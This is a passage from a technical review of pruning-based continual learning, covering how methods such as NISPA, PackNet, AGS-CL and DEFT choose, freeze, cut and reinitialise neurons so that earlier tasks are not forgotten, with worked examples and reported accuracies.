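Golkar and his co-authors used margins from 0.05% to 2% in their main experiments. The smallest allows only three more errors in a validation set of 6,000 images. They used it on ten permuted MNIST tasks and ended with an average test accuracy of 98.42%, compared with 98.48% for ordinary training on a single task. Image tasks needed wider margins, and a small network filled up sooner with a margin of 1% than with one of 2%.

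### Fine-tuning after pruning

When an algorithm removes neurons, the remaining ones still have weights that suited the larger network. Fine-tuning trains those weights for a few more epochs on the same task, and must happen while the task's data is still available. Golkar and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main experiments to keep the method simple and the comparisons direct, but tried it on CIFAR-10 followed by five tasks from CIFAR-100. They widened the margin to 4%, pruned once, and retrained the remaining weights for 20 epochs at a tenth of the original learning rate.

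The first task ended with almost no loss, and if anything did slightly better than before pruning. The other tasks improved significantly. The margin therefore limits the damage before fine-tuning, and a network that can be fine-tuned afterwards can use a wider margin. But this experiment changed the margin and added fine-tuning at the same time, so some of the gain on later tasks may come from having more free neurons.

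Pruning can also alternate with retraining. Ball, Li and colleagues tested this in *A Study on Efficiency in Continual Learning Inspired by Human Learning* (2020) with PackNet, which prunes individual weights. They divided a fixed total of retraining epochs among different numbers of pruning rounds. On two-class digit tasks with 99.5% of the weights pruned, many rounds worked best, and the error was 1.5% with the best number of rounds and 3% with the worst. On CIFAR-10, where the total was only six epochs, a single round was often best. More rounds reliably helped only when each round got as many epochs as a single round would have had.

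### Keeping a share of the activation

NISPA, the sparse-network method of Gurbuz and Dovrolis, keeps the smallest set of neurons that accounts for a given fraction $\tau$ of a layer's total activation, rather than setting a threshold on individual neurons. It adds neurons one at a time, most active first, until it reaches that fraction.

In the running example, suppose the ten neurons of layer A have total activations on task 1 of 40, 25, 14, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 100. The cumulative totals for the first four are 40, 65, 79 and 87. With $\tau=0.85$ the algorithm stops at the fourth neuron, so four stay active and six become free.

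Active neurons from earlier tasks count towards the fraction. If task 1's four neurons account for 60% of layer A's activation on task 2, the algorithm only has to find another 25% among the free neurons. If they account for 85%, task 2 takes no new neurons in that layer. A task that resembles earlier ones therefore tends to take fewer neurons, even though the algorithm doesn't measure the resemblance.

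NISPA also lowers $\tau$ gradually during training. It divides the training on each task into phases of a few epochs, usually five. After phase $p$ it selects neurons with

$$\tau_p=\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{p\,\pi}{k}\Big)$$

where $k$ is usually 30. The fraction falls slowly at first and then faster. Gurbuz and Dovrolis reason that activations are erratic early in training, so strict selection at that point would be premature. If the ten activations above stayed the same throughout, the selection would shrink like this:

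| Phase | Fraction of activation | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.933 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.835 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.500 | 2 |

After each selection, the algorithm removes the connections from unselected neurons into selected ones, trains for another phase and measures validation accuracy. The extra phase also serves as fine-tuning. If accuracy is more than 0.75 percentage points below the best so far on CIFAR-10, or 2.5 on CIFAR-100, training stops and the network returns to its state one phase earlier. This is graceful forgetting again, but it tightens the selection step by step in one training run instead of using a grid of separate runs.

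The evidence for the cosine shape is weak. Gurbuz and Dovrolis compared it with a steady drop of 0.05 per phase. The cosine gave 75.9% against 74.7% on CIFAR-100, and 91.6% against 91.0% on a mixture of letters, digits and clothing. When they didn't reinitialise free neurons between tasks, the steady drop did slightly better on both datasets. The gaps on CIFAR-100 are also about the size of the variation between runs. Tightening gradually may well be useful, but the exact curve probably isn't important.

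### A fixed budget

The simplest rule lets every task keep the same fraction of the capacity still free. Mallya and Lazebnik remove a fixed percentage of the weights still available in each layer, then retrain. Ball and colleagues show how to choose the percentage. To have a fraction $p$ of the network free after $T$ tasks, each task must leave free a fraction $p^{1/T}$ of what was free when it began.

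To have 20% of the neurons free after ten tasks, each task leaves $0.2^{1/10}$, or 85%, of the neurons that are still free and keeps the other 15%. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the first task gets 149 and the tenth gets 35. The network never fills up completely, but each task gets fewer new neurons than the one before, however difficult it is.

Vahedifar and colleagues fix each task's budget as a share of the whole network, for example one tenth when there will be ten tasks. The budget covers all the neurons a task uses, including ones that earlier tasks already rely on, so ten tasks with a budget of 50% each can fit in one network. In their class-incremental runs, two tasks typically shared 30% to 50% of the neurons that at least one of them used.

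The best budget depended on the data. On CIFAR-100, accuracy kept rising up to a budget of 50% (see the previous section). On Tiny-ImageNet split into ten tasks, it rose from 69.9% with a budget of 3% to 74.7% with 10%, and then stayed level. On Tiny-ImageNet split into 20 tasks, it peaked at a budget of 10%, although the differences at larger budgets were within the variation between runs.

A preset budget also allows pruning early in training. *Pruned Adaptation Modules* (2026) describes a method for large pretrained models that trains a small convolutional module for each task. After the first epoch, it ranks the module's channels by the sum of their weights' absolute values and removes the lowest-ranked until the module reaches a chosen sparsity. The rest of training then serves as fine-tuning. One epoch may be too little training to base a permanent choice on, though NISPA's finding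 that activations are already lopsided after one epoch is mildly encouraging.

### Signs of too much or too little pruning

Golkar and colleagues note that making a network sparser first improves its performance on new data, as other forms of regularisation do, but eventually lowers both training and validation accuracy. Over-pruning can therefore be detected immediately, while the task's data is still available, so the algorithm can lower the threshold or fine-tune.

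Under-pruning is harder to notice, because the network does well on the current task. The harm appears later, when too few neurons are free for the network to learn new tasks well. By then the old data is gone, so the algorithm can't check which of the old task's neurons it could have freed. This is a good reason to prune somewhat too hard and then fine-tune, instead of keeping neurons just in case.

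Gurbuz and Dovrolis ran the method of Golkar and his co-authors as a baseline and saw what looks like under-pruning. The method did about as well as NISPA in a fully connected network, but in convolutional networks it did no better than methods that only discourage changes to important weights. Gurbuz and Dovrolis attribute this to the method freezing most of the filters within a few tasks. Golkar and his co-authors had the same trouble in their small convolutional network, where the first task alone nearly filled the first two layers. Those layers had only 32 filters each, so the network's shape was partly responsible.

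Researchers can also look for unused weights after the network has learned the whole sequence. Vahedifar and colleagues trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, then deleted increasing fractions of its weights. Class-incremental accuracy held at about 50% until 30% of the weights were gone, and collapsed at 40%. Nearly a third of the weights therefore contributed little, but the test doesn't show whether they were in neurons that no task had claimed or in neurons that tasks had kept unnecessarily.

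Pruning each task well can still leave the network with more weights than it needs, because the algorithm never sees all the tasks together. Ball and colleagues compared PackNet with a network trained on every task at once. At matched accuracy, PackNet used 1.6 to 3.3 times as many weights on digits and 2.3 to 2.8 times as many on CIFAR-10. Ball and colleagues attribute the difference to freezing, which prevents old tasks' weights from adapting to make room for new tasks.

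### What each rule costs to tune

Jung and colleagues criticise the activation threshold as cumbersome to tune and dependent on a separate validation set. Their own method avoids the threshold, but its penalty strength needs tuning instead. The values they chose ranged from 0.5 for bird photographs to 40 for a sequence of eight different datasets. The learning rate explains some of this spread, since the proximal step depends on the penalty strength multiplied by the learning rate. That product was 0.0025 for the birds, 0.007 for handwritten alphabets, 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and 0.02 for CIFAR-10 followed by CIFAR-100, which is still an eightfold range. Trying another penalty also means training the network again, whereas trying another threshold takes a few test runs.

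NISPA needs values for the length of a phase, the permitted drop in accuracy, the schedule and the density of connections. Gurbuz and Dovrolis report that performance is not sensitive to the exact values and that densities between 5% and 20% work best. NISPA also has to store copies of the network from earlier phases so that it can revert to them. A fixed budget is the easiest to set because it is one number and needs no search, but choosing that number sensibly requires guessing how many tasks will come.

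Any of these settings can look better in a paper than it would in use, because a system that meets tasks one at a time can't try several penalties on the whole sequence and keep the one with the best final score. Vahedifar and colleagues avoid this by choosing their settings on the first task's validation data and never changing them. Golkar and colleagues did the same for the penalty and learning rate on permuted MNIST, where every task is equally hard. When tasks differ in difficulty, settings that suit the first may prune a later one too much or too little. Step 2 of graceful forgetting can be repeated for each new task without using later tasks, but this requires a full grid search every time.

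## Cutting and freezing connections to protect earlier tasks

After sorting each layer's neurons into active and free, the algorithm fixes some of the weights between neurons and sets others to zero. This guarantees that training the free neurons on the next task doesn't change the network's answers to earlier tasks.

### Two ways to disturb an old task

An active neuron's output depends on its incoming weights and on the outputs of the neurons below it, so training on a new task can disturb it by changing either. Suppose an active neuron in layer B has a weight of 1 from an active neuron in layer A and a weight of 0.1 from a free neuron in A. For an image from task 1, the two neurons in A output 2 and 0.5, so the neuron in B receives a weighted sum of 2.05.

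If training on task 2 moves the larger weight from 1 to 0.7, the sum falls to 1.45. Jung and colleagues call this model drift. If both weights stay fixed but task 2 retrains the free neuron so that it outputs 12 on the same image, the sum rises to 3.2, which is interference. Gurbuz and Dovrolis point out that retraining any neuron on a path from the input to the active neuron can cause this change, even if that neuron is not in the layer directly below.

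Regularisation methods such as elastic weight consolidation discourage drift in important weights but do not address interference. In Gurbuz and Dovrolis's tests on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, these methods trailed NISPA by the widest margin on the earliest tasks. Gurbuz and Dovrolis suggest that small changes lower in the network accumulate over successive tasks. Their explanation fits the results, but they did not measure the effects of drift and interference separately.

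### Four groups of weights

Every weight between two layers falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the neurons at its two ends are active or free. In the running example, with ten neurons in each layer and four of them active, the groups have these sizes:

| From (layer A) | To (layer B) | What the algorithm does | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Freezes the weight at its current value | 4 × 4 = 16 |
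| Free | Active | Sets the weight to zero for good | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Active | Free | Lets the next task train it (a reuse connection) | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Free | Free | Lets the next task train it | 6 × 6 = 36 |

Golkar and colleagues call the weights in the top two rows active weights and interference weights, and those in both bottom rows free weights. Whether a weight can still change depends only on the neuron it leads into, so one bit per neuron is enough to record which weights are trainable.

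For any pair of layers A and B, if a fraction $p$ of A and a fraction $q$ of B are active, the algorithm freezes $pq$ of the weights between them and cuts $(1-p)q$. The remaining $1-q$ stay trainable, regardless of $p$. If both layers have the same active fraction, the share of weights cut is largest at $p=q=0.5$, where it is a quarter.

The algorithm treats the network's input as active, because training doesn't change an image's pixels. It therefore cuts no connections between the input and the first hidden layer. It freezes the weights into that layer's active neurons and leaves the weights into its other neurons trainable.

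Now suppose task 2 uses two more neurons in each layer, so that six are active and four are free. Only 28 of the 36 weights between active neurons can be nonzero. The other eight lead from task 2's neurons into task 1's, and the algorithm cut them before task 2 began. After task 2, it cuts another eight, from the four free neurons in A into task 2's two neurons in B. That leaves 40 weights for task 3. Signals can pass from the neurons of earlier tasks to those of later tasks, but not back.

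### Why the old outputs cannot change

Let $\mathbf{h}^{l}_a$ and $\mathbf{h}^{l}_f$ be the outputs of the active and free neurons in layer $l$. The active neurons in the next layer compute

$$\mathbf{h}^{l+1}_a=\max\big(0,\ W_{aa}\,\mathbf{h}^{l}_a+W_{fa}\,\mathbf{h}^{l}_f+\mathbf{b}_a\big)$$

where $W_{aa}$ holds the weights from active to active neurons, $W_{fa}$ those from free to active neurons, and $\mathbf{b}_a$ the active neurons' biases. Cutting sets $W_{fa}$ to zero, so the middle term vanishes however much the free neurons change.

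The proof then goes up the network one layer at a time. For any given input, the bottom layer receives the same numbers before and after training on task 2. If the active neurons in layer $l$ give the same outputs as before, so do those in layer $l+1$, because $W_{aa}$ and $\mathbf{b}_a$ are frozen and the active neurons have no other incoming connections. The same argument applies at each layer up to the old task's head, which therefore gives the same answers as before.

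Mobahi and Bartlett prove this for their own method, described below. The result is exact and holds for every input, however long the new training lasts and however different the new task is. But it assumes that signals pass between layers only through weights the algorithm can cut, which is not true of residual networks.

Jung and colleagues cut connections permanently but freeze the rest more loosely. For a neuron with importance score $\Omega$, their proximal step pulls the incoming weights back towards the values $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ they had after the previous task:

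$$\mathbf{w}=\hat{\mathbf{w}}+\gamma(\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{w}}),\qquad \gamma=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\eta\lambda\Omega}{\|\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|}\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ holds the weights after ordinary training, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01 and the neuron's score is 2, each step moves the weights back by up to 0.02. Weights that have drifted by 0.015 return exactly to their old values, but weights that have drifted by 0.05 end up 0.03 away. A neuron with a high score is effectively frozen, but one with a low score can still drift, and then the proof no longer applies.

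### What the cut itself costs

The proof compares the network just after cutting with the same network later. The cut itself can still reduce accuracy on the old task, because a free neuron may have had low but nonzero activations on that task's data.

Mobahi and Bartlett bound this loss using capacity, the root-mean-square size of what a neuron sends to the layer above. Cutting removes the vector $\sum_j h_j\mathbf{w}_j$ from the inputs of the active neurons above, where $j$ runs over the free neurons and $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds the cut weights of neuron $j$. By the triangle inequality, the size of this sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms. The size of each term is at most the neuron's capacity, since the cut weights are only some of its outgoing weights. If no free neuron has a capacity above $\tau$, the total change is at most $\tau$ times the number of free neurons, which is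 0.3 for the six free neurons in layer A and a $\tau$ of 0.05.

The bound concerns the inputs to the next layer, so it is a weak guide to accuracy. Mobahi and Bartlett also divide each layer's bound by the total capacity of the frozen neurons above it and add up the results. This sum doesn't limit the change in the network's answers, because the weights of later layers can amplify errors from earlier ones. Measuring validation accuracy after the cut is a more direct check, and fine-tuning can then repair some of the damage if the task's data is still available.

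### Keeping frozen neurons frozen

A weight can still change when its gradient is set to zero, because many optimisers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step regardless of its gradient. With the learning rate of 0.0001 and decay of 0.01 that Aguilar used for language models, a weight shrinks by one part in a million per step, or almost 10% over 100,000 steps. Aguilar's code prevents these updates, in some runs by restoring a saved copy of the frozen weights after each step, and Aguilar confirmed that every frozen weight was bit-for-bit unchanged after training.

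Momentum, a running average of recent gradients, can also move a weight whose current gradient is zero. Mobahi and Bartlett zero the gradients before passing them to the optimiser, so a frozen weight never accumulates momentum.

A less obvious problem is that batch normalisation can change a neuron's output even when its weights are frozen. At test time, it standardises each neuron's sum with a running mean and variance collected during training, and these keep changing as the network trains on new data. Suppose a neuron's sum had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on task 1. An image with a sum of 3 then gives 1 after standardisation. If training on task 2 moves the running mean to 4, the same image gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron no longer responds to it.

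Mallya and Lazebnik solve this in PackNet by fixing all normalisation values and biases after the first round of pruning and retraining. Separate normalisation values for each task gave better results but would have required storing four more lists of numbers per normalisation layer. Separate biases made no noticeable difference. For example, the error on car models was 18.17% with separate biases and 18.08% with shared ones.

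Mobahi and Bartlett also freeze each frozen neuron's learned scale and shift, but let its running mean and variance follow the new data. They restore the original mean and variance before testing the old task. This works only if the task is known at test time.

### The output layer

The same four groups apply to the head. Suppose layer B is the last hidden layer and task 1 has two possible answers. Its head then has 2 × 10 = 20 weights. The algorithm freezes the eight weights from active neurons and cuts the 12 from free ones. Task 2 gets a new head, whose 20 weights connect to all ten neurons in B. If task 2 ends up using six active neurons, its head keeps the 12 weights from those neurons and loses the other eight.

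When all tasks share one head, the 12 weights from free neurons into the outputs can't be cut, because task 2 uses them. Golkar and colleagues' shared-head version therefore multiplies the outputs of the last hidden layer by a mask that passes only the current task's own neurons (four for task 1). The biases of the shared outputs have to stay fixed after task 1, since every task uses them. All tasks must also have the same number of possible answers.

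Gurbuz and Dovrolis build all the heads at the start and ignore those that don't belong to the current task. This is equivalent to adding heads one at a time, but it suits their method, which replaces each connection it cuts with a new one elsewhere in the same layer. When the algorithm cuts a connection into task 1's head, it can grow one into a later task's head. The drawback is having to decide in advance how many outputs the network will need.

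Separate output heads don't help in class-incremental testing, where the system must choose among the classes from all tasks. Gurbuz and Dovrolis's version for that setting leaves the output weights trainable and mixes a few stored images from earlier classes into training. On CIFAR-10, it reached 38% accuracy with 10 stored images per class and 57% with 100, compared with 80% for a network trained on all ten classes together. The hidden neurons kept their old features, but the output layer could not learn to distinguish the classes well from so few examples.

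### Masks instead of cuts

PackNet protects earlier tasks by freezing the weights they use, without permanently cutting any connections. Mallya and Lazebnik illustrate this with a single filter of 25 weights. After task 1, the algorithm prunes 15 of them, then retrains and freezes the other 10. For task 2, it trains the 15 pruned weights while also using the 10 frozen ones. It then prunes five of the 15 and freezes the remaining 10, leaving five for task 3. To run task 1 later, the system switches off all but the first 10 weights. It uses 20 for task 2 and all 25 for task 3.

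Each task uses all the weights of the tasks before it, so the system needs to store only one small number per weight, recording which task first used it. Two bits are enough for four tasks. For VGG-16, which has 537 MB of weights, this takes about 34 MB, or one sixteenth of the network's size. Winning SubNetworks also masks individual weights, but each task selects its own, so one task number per weight isn't enough and the system needs one bit per weight for every task.

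Masking leaves more weights available for later tasks than cutting does. In the running example, a mask method that keeps 16 weights for task 1 leaves the other 84 for task 2, while cutting leaves only 60.

On the other hand, a mask method can't produce outputs for several tasks in one pass. Suppose task 1's weights give a ReLU neuron a sum of 1, and the weights added for task 2 contribute −3. The neuron outputs 1 with task 1's mask and 0 with task 2's mask. The next layer can't recover the 1 from the 0, so the network has to run once for each task. If connections are cut instead, one pass can feed every task's head, which is useful when, for instance, a system has to name both the bird and the place in a photograph.

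Mallya and Lazebnik tested both approaches by adding one new task at a time to a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. These are the error rates:

| New task | Only a new head | Whole filters freed, connections cut | Single weights freed, masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 36.76% | 35.73% | 24.23% |
| Car models | 56.42% | 34.78% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 13.31% | 8.79% |

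Masks were far better and also did less harm to ImageNet performance, with error rising from 28.42% to 29.33% with masks and to 30.70% with cuts. But the two versions also differed in how much of the network they freed, and where. The mask version freed 50% of the weights in each layer. The filter version freed about 30% of the units, and 3,730 of those 4,000 were in the fully connected layers near the output. That left very little to train in the convolutional layers, where another of Mallya and Lazebnik's experiments found the largest gains from training. The result therefore reflects where the pruning rule freed capacity at least as much as any weakness in cutting.

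### DEFT

Dispersed Elastic Fine-Tuning, or DEFT, is Mobahi and Bartlett's method for adapting a trained network to one new task. It first merges near-duplicate neurons into one, which frees the others. It then scores each neuron by how much removing it harms the network during a trial compression, and freezes the neurons scoring above a chosen percentile.

A structural mask then cuts the connections from trainable to frozen neurons. For the weight from neuron $k$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above, the mask is

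$$M_{jk}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } k \text{ is trainable and } j \text{ is frozen}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm multiplies the weights by this mask once, before the new training starts. Unlike PackNet, it never has to swap masks when the task changes. The trainable neurons start from their old weights instead of random ones.

Mobahi and Bartlett trained an eight-layer network in the style of VGG on 20 classes from CIFAR-100, then adapted it to SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. The table gives average accuracies over 20 runs:

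| Method | New task (SVHN) | Old task (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | 94.09% | 7.52% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 93.94% | 6.74% |
| Train only a new head | 36.11% | 63.13% |
| DEFT | 89.79% | 52.14% |

Guessing would score 5% on the old task, so the top two methods both forgot almost everything. Elastic weight consolidation may have done worse than it had to, because Mobahi and Bartlett chose its penalty strength using only 1,000 SVHN training images and then trained on the full set, which gave the weights far more time to drift. DEFT is less affected by this problem because its frozen neurons can't drift, however long training lasts.

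DEFT's old-task accuracy is 11 points lower than that of the network that only gained a new head and kept its hidden layers unchanged. Training can't have caused this loss, so it must come from the merging and cutting beforehand. Aguilar later ran DEFT without merging and got almost the same result, 52.09%, so cutting probably accounts for nearly all of the loss.

### Testing the cuts

To measure how much the cuts matter, Aguilar used the same pair of tasks and froze either 40% or 70% of the neurons, chosen by removal-value, by DEFT's rule or at random. For each choice, Aguilar trained one version with the connections from trainable into frozen neurons cut and another with them intact. All versions used the same learning rate and 20 pairs of old and new tasks (four random seeds, each with five draws of CIFAR-100 classes).

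All the versions reached between 80% and 82% on the new task, so the differences lie in how much of the old task they kept:

| Neurons frozen | Chosen by | Old-task accuracy, connections cut | Old-task accuracy, connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Random | 5.03% | 7.36% |
| 40% | DEFT's rule | 13.88% | 6.21% |
| 40% | Removal-value | 18.54% | 6.67% |
| 70% | Random | 8.69% | 6.99% |
| 70% | DEFT's rule | 52.11% | 5.08% |
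| 70% | Removal-value | 57.33% | 5.58% |

With the connections intact, accuracy on the old task stayed between 5% and 7.4%, barely above guessing, even when 70% of the neurons were frozen. In this test, interference alone was enough to make the network lose almost all of its ability on the old task.

Without cuts, the choice of neurons to freeze also stopped mattering. With 70% of neurons frozen, choosing them by removal-value kept 48.6 points more old-task accuracy than choosing at random when connections were cut, and 1.4 points less when they were not. A good score identifies neurons that can do the old task on their own, which helps only if the other neurons are then kept from affecting them.

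Cutting connections did not help randomly chosen neurons much either. With 40% of neurons frozen, it made them slightly worse, because each frozen neuron lost the 60% of its inputs that came from trainable neurons, whether or not those inputs mattered.

The results with 40% frozen suggest that cutting too much can hurt performance. Aguilar also trained all the weights, with no freezing, at a learning rate 20 times lower. This fine-tuning kept 32.56% on the old task and reached 80.98% on the new one. Cutting with the best choice of neurons did worse than this at 40% frozen and much better at 70%. A separate run at 55% frozen, under slightly different conditions, fell in between, at 43.81% for removal-value.

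The network probably lost so much at 40% because its original training did not prepare it for pruning and it was not fine-tuned on the old task afterwards. That training followed DEFT's protocol, which penalises large weights but does not push all of a neuron's weights to zero as a group penalty does. The loop described earlier would have kept more than 40% of this network, because it checks validation accuracy when deciding how many neurons to free.

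The evidence for removal-value's five-point lead over DEFT's rule at 70% frozen is weaker than the evidence for cutting. On a second pair of tasks, both drawn from CIFAR classes, Aguilar found no clear difference between the two rules at equal new-task accuracy, although removal-value still beat random choice by a wide margin. Aguilar also compared cut and intact connections in a vision transformer. With DEFT's rule, image accuracy fell from 72.8% to 4.4% with the cuts and to 3.0% without them. The cuts did not isolate the frozen neurons, because signals could still reach them through residual connections, which skip layers. The only comparison of fully isolated and exposed frozen neurons used the move from CIFAR-100 to SVHN in one small network.

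### Starting with a sparse network

Before training a network with NISPA, Gurbuz and Dovrolis delete most of its connections at random, leaving 20% in fully connected networks and 10% in convolutional ones. They argue that this makes tasks easier to separate. Protecting a neuron means freezing or cutting its connections from the layer below. If that layer has ten neurons, this affects ten connections in a dense network but only about two at 20% density.

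Cutting removes fewer connections from a sparse network, but not necessarily a smaller share of them. If 20 connections are scattered at random between layers A and B, about 4.8 of them, or 24%, lead from free to active neurons, the same share as in the dense network. The bigger advantage of a sparse network is that it has room to grow replacements. After cutting five connections, NISPA adds five new ones at random among the unused positions that lead into free neurons. A dense network has no such positions, because every possible connection into a free neuron already exists.

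The difference adds up over a sequence of tasks. Gurbuz and Dovrolis ran Golkar and colleagues' method, which starts with a dense network, on five tasks of digits, letters and clothing. By the start of the fifth task, only 73% of its connections were left. NISPA's density stayed at 20% throughout. NISPA can't guarantee a constant density at about 80% or more, because there may be too few empty positions to replace every connection it cuts.

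When Gurbuz and Dovrolis varied the density, accuracy peaked at an intermediate value on every sequence of tasks. At higher densities, the neurons were too interconnected to separate cleanly, and at lower densities, the network was too sparse to learn the tasks well. Gurbuz and Dovrolis could not predict the best density for a new sequence more precisely than the 5% to 20% range mentioned earlier. They also varied the density only in NISPA, which regrows what it cuts, so the best density might be different for a method that cuts without regrowing.

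In a sparse network, a neuron can lose all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. If a free neuron has no outgoing connections, NISPA links it to a random free neuron in the next layer. If an active neuron has no inputs from other active neurons, NISPA makes it free again. The first layer of a convolutional network stays dense for a similar reason. Each of its filters reads only the three colour channels, and at 10% density a filter would have a 73% (0.9³) chance of losing all three.

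## Reinitialising the freed neurons

Once the algorithm has cut and frozen the old task's connections, only the weights into free neurons can still change. The running example has 60 free neurons. Most methods give these weights new random values before the next task starts. Otherwise some freed neurons would never begin to learn, and others would start from values that suited the previous task.

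### Why freed neurons can get stuck

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. For the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above, the gradient is a product:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}=x_i\cdot[z_j>0]\cdot\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

Here $L$ is the error, $x_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and $z_j$ is the sum that goes into neuron $j$'s ReLU. The bracket equals 1 if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the sum of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights, each multiplied by $\delta_k$, the rate at which the error changes with the sum that goes into neuron $k$. If any factor is zero for every example, the weight never changes.

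A group penalty leaves a free neuron with incoming weights of exactly zero. Its sum is then just its bias, so it outputs zero for every input unless the bias is positive. Its outgoing connections carry nothing either, because the algorithm has cut those into active neurons, and the weights into other free neurons are also zero. Jung and colleagues therefore randomise the weights.

A dead ReLU neuron may still be able to learn. Its input sum was negative for all of the old task's data, but an image from the new task might push it above zero. If none does, the neuron stays stuck. *SingularClip* (2026), a paper on networks that gradually lose the ability to learn, describes the same problem in ordinary training. Neurons that respond to almost no inputs get vanishing gradients, so their weights barely change and the network behaves like a smaller one.

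Methods that free merely quiet neurons face a different problem, because those neurons keep small working weights. Gurbuz and Dovrolis observed that these neurons start the next task with a bias from the last one, which hinders learning. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that the optimiser's momentum is also biased towards earlier tasks, so it makes sense to clear the momentum of every weight that gets a new value. The same paper finds that networks lose less of their ability to learn when the data changes gradually, but tasks in the pruning loop usually change abruptly.

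The freed neurons' new weights have to be random, because two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights get identical gradients and would stay copies of each other.

### Zero first, then randomise

Jung and colleagues' method, AGS-CL, reinitialises in two steps after each task:

1. Set every weight out of a free neuron to zero.
2. Give each free neuron, with probability $\rho$, a fresh random set of incoming weights.

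The order matters because both steps apply to a weight between two free neurons. In the running example, step 1 zeroes the 60 weights out of layer A's free neurons, of which 24 go to active neurons in B and 36 to free ones. Step 2, with $\rho=1$, would then redraw the 60 weights into B's free neurons, including those 36. The 24 weights into active neurons stay at zero, which prevents interference.

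In the reverse order, the 36 weights between free neurons would end at zero. The free neurons in A would then have no outgoing connections, so the new task couldn't use them. B's free neurons could still learn, but only from features learned in task 1.

Setting $\rho$ below 1 keeps some neurons in reserve. On CIFAR-100, Jung and colleagues used 0.3, so on average 18 of the 60 weights get random values. Of these, 7.2 come from active neurons and 10.8 from free ones. But only 30% of the free neurons in A have been redrawn, and the others are usually silent, so only about 3.2 of the 10.8 carry a signal. The new task therefore starts with about 10 useful weights instead of 60, and most of them take old features as input. A neuron has a 4% chance ($0.7^9$) of not being redrawn in any of the nine draws between ten tasks.

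In a sweep of $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the exact value made little difference. The two extremes reached the same final average accuracy, though 0.1 did worse early on because too few neurons were available to learn, and 0.5 did worse later because the early tasks had used up too much of the network. The best value was 0.5 for the longest sequence, 50 handwritten alphabets, and 0.1 for ten tasks of bird photographs, although the CIFAR-100 results would suggest a lower $\rho$ for longer sequences. The best $\rho$ probably depends as much on how much of the network each task needs as on the number of tasks.

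Tousside and colleagues also reinitialise unimportant filters instead of discarding them. When they protected old filters but left out the penalty that empties the others, their network handled five tasks of house-number digits. In a sequence of 25 tasks, however, it soon learned new ones poorly. A shortage of free neurons can therefore easily go unnoticed in a short test.

### Measuring plasticity and stability

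To separate the effects of the two steps, Jung and colleagues defined one score for learning new tasks and another for keeping old ones. With $R_{i,j}$ again the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $R_i^*$ the accuracy on task $i$ of a network that trains on each task in turn with no protection, the scores are

$$\mathcal{P}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{R_{i,i}}{R_i^*}\qquad\qquad \mathcal{S}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{R_{T,j}}{\max_{j\le i\le T}R_{i,j}}$$

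Plasticity, $\mathcal{P}$, compares the accuracy on each new task with what unrestricted training achieves. Stability, $\mathcal{S}$, compares the final accuracy on each task with the network's highest accuracy on that task.

The earlier example network scored 95%, 92% and 90% on three tasks when it learned them, and 60%, 80% and 90% at the end of training. If the first scores were also its best, its stability is (60/95 + 80/92 + 90/90)/3, or 0.83. If unrestricted training reaches 95%, 93% and 92%, its plasticity is 0.99. Stability can't exceed 1, and the last task always adds 1 to the sum because no task comes after it.

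Plasticity can exceed 1 without forward transfer, although Jung and colleagues interpret values above 1 as forward transfer. On a sequence of eight Atari games, AGS-CL's plasticity was well above 1 on three, including the first. The first game had no earlier game to benefit from, so its gain must have come from something else, such as the sparsity penalty or chance.

### What each step contributes

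Jung and colleagues ran AGS-CL on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with both steps, each step alone, and neither. They varied how strongly the method holds old weights in place to get a curve of plasticity against stability for each version.

The full method forgot almost nothing, with stability close to 1. Removing the zeroing step mainly reduced stability, and removing the randomising step mainly reduced plasticity. Removing both gave about the same result as removing only the randomising step. This makes sense because an inactive neuron can't disturb an old task, so zeroing its outgoing weights matters only once it becomes active.

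The share of free neurons supports the same explanation. With both steps, it fell steadily as the network learned more tasks, but with neither, it levelled off and the remaining free neurons were never used. The paper gives these results as curves without a table, so they are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size.

### Redrawing every unfrozen weight

NISPA, Gurbuz and Dovrolis's sparse-network method, has no counterpart to $\rho$. Between tasks, it redraws every weight that isn't frozen. During a task, it grows new connections to replace those it cuts, and draws their weights from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the layer's existing weights. New connections therefore start at a scale typical of their layer.

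Gurbuz and Dovrolis tested redrawing between tasks with both of their schedules for tightening the selection of neurons:

| Tasks | Schedule | Accuracy with redrawing | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, letters and clothing | Cosine | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| Digits, letters and clothing | Steady | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cosine | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Steady | 74.7% | 75.5% |

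Redrawing raised accuracy by about a point with the cosine schedule and left it unchanged or slightly lower with the steady one. The standard deviations on CIFAR-100 were 0.5 to 1.3 points, so the bias from the previous task seems to be a minor problem in NISPA.

This doesn't contradict Jung and colleagues' result, because NISPA's free neurons are only less active than the others and can still learn starting from their old weights. The more thoroughly pruning silences the neurons, the more it matters to redraw their weights.

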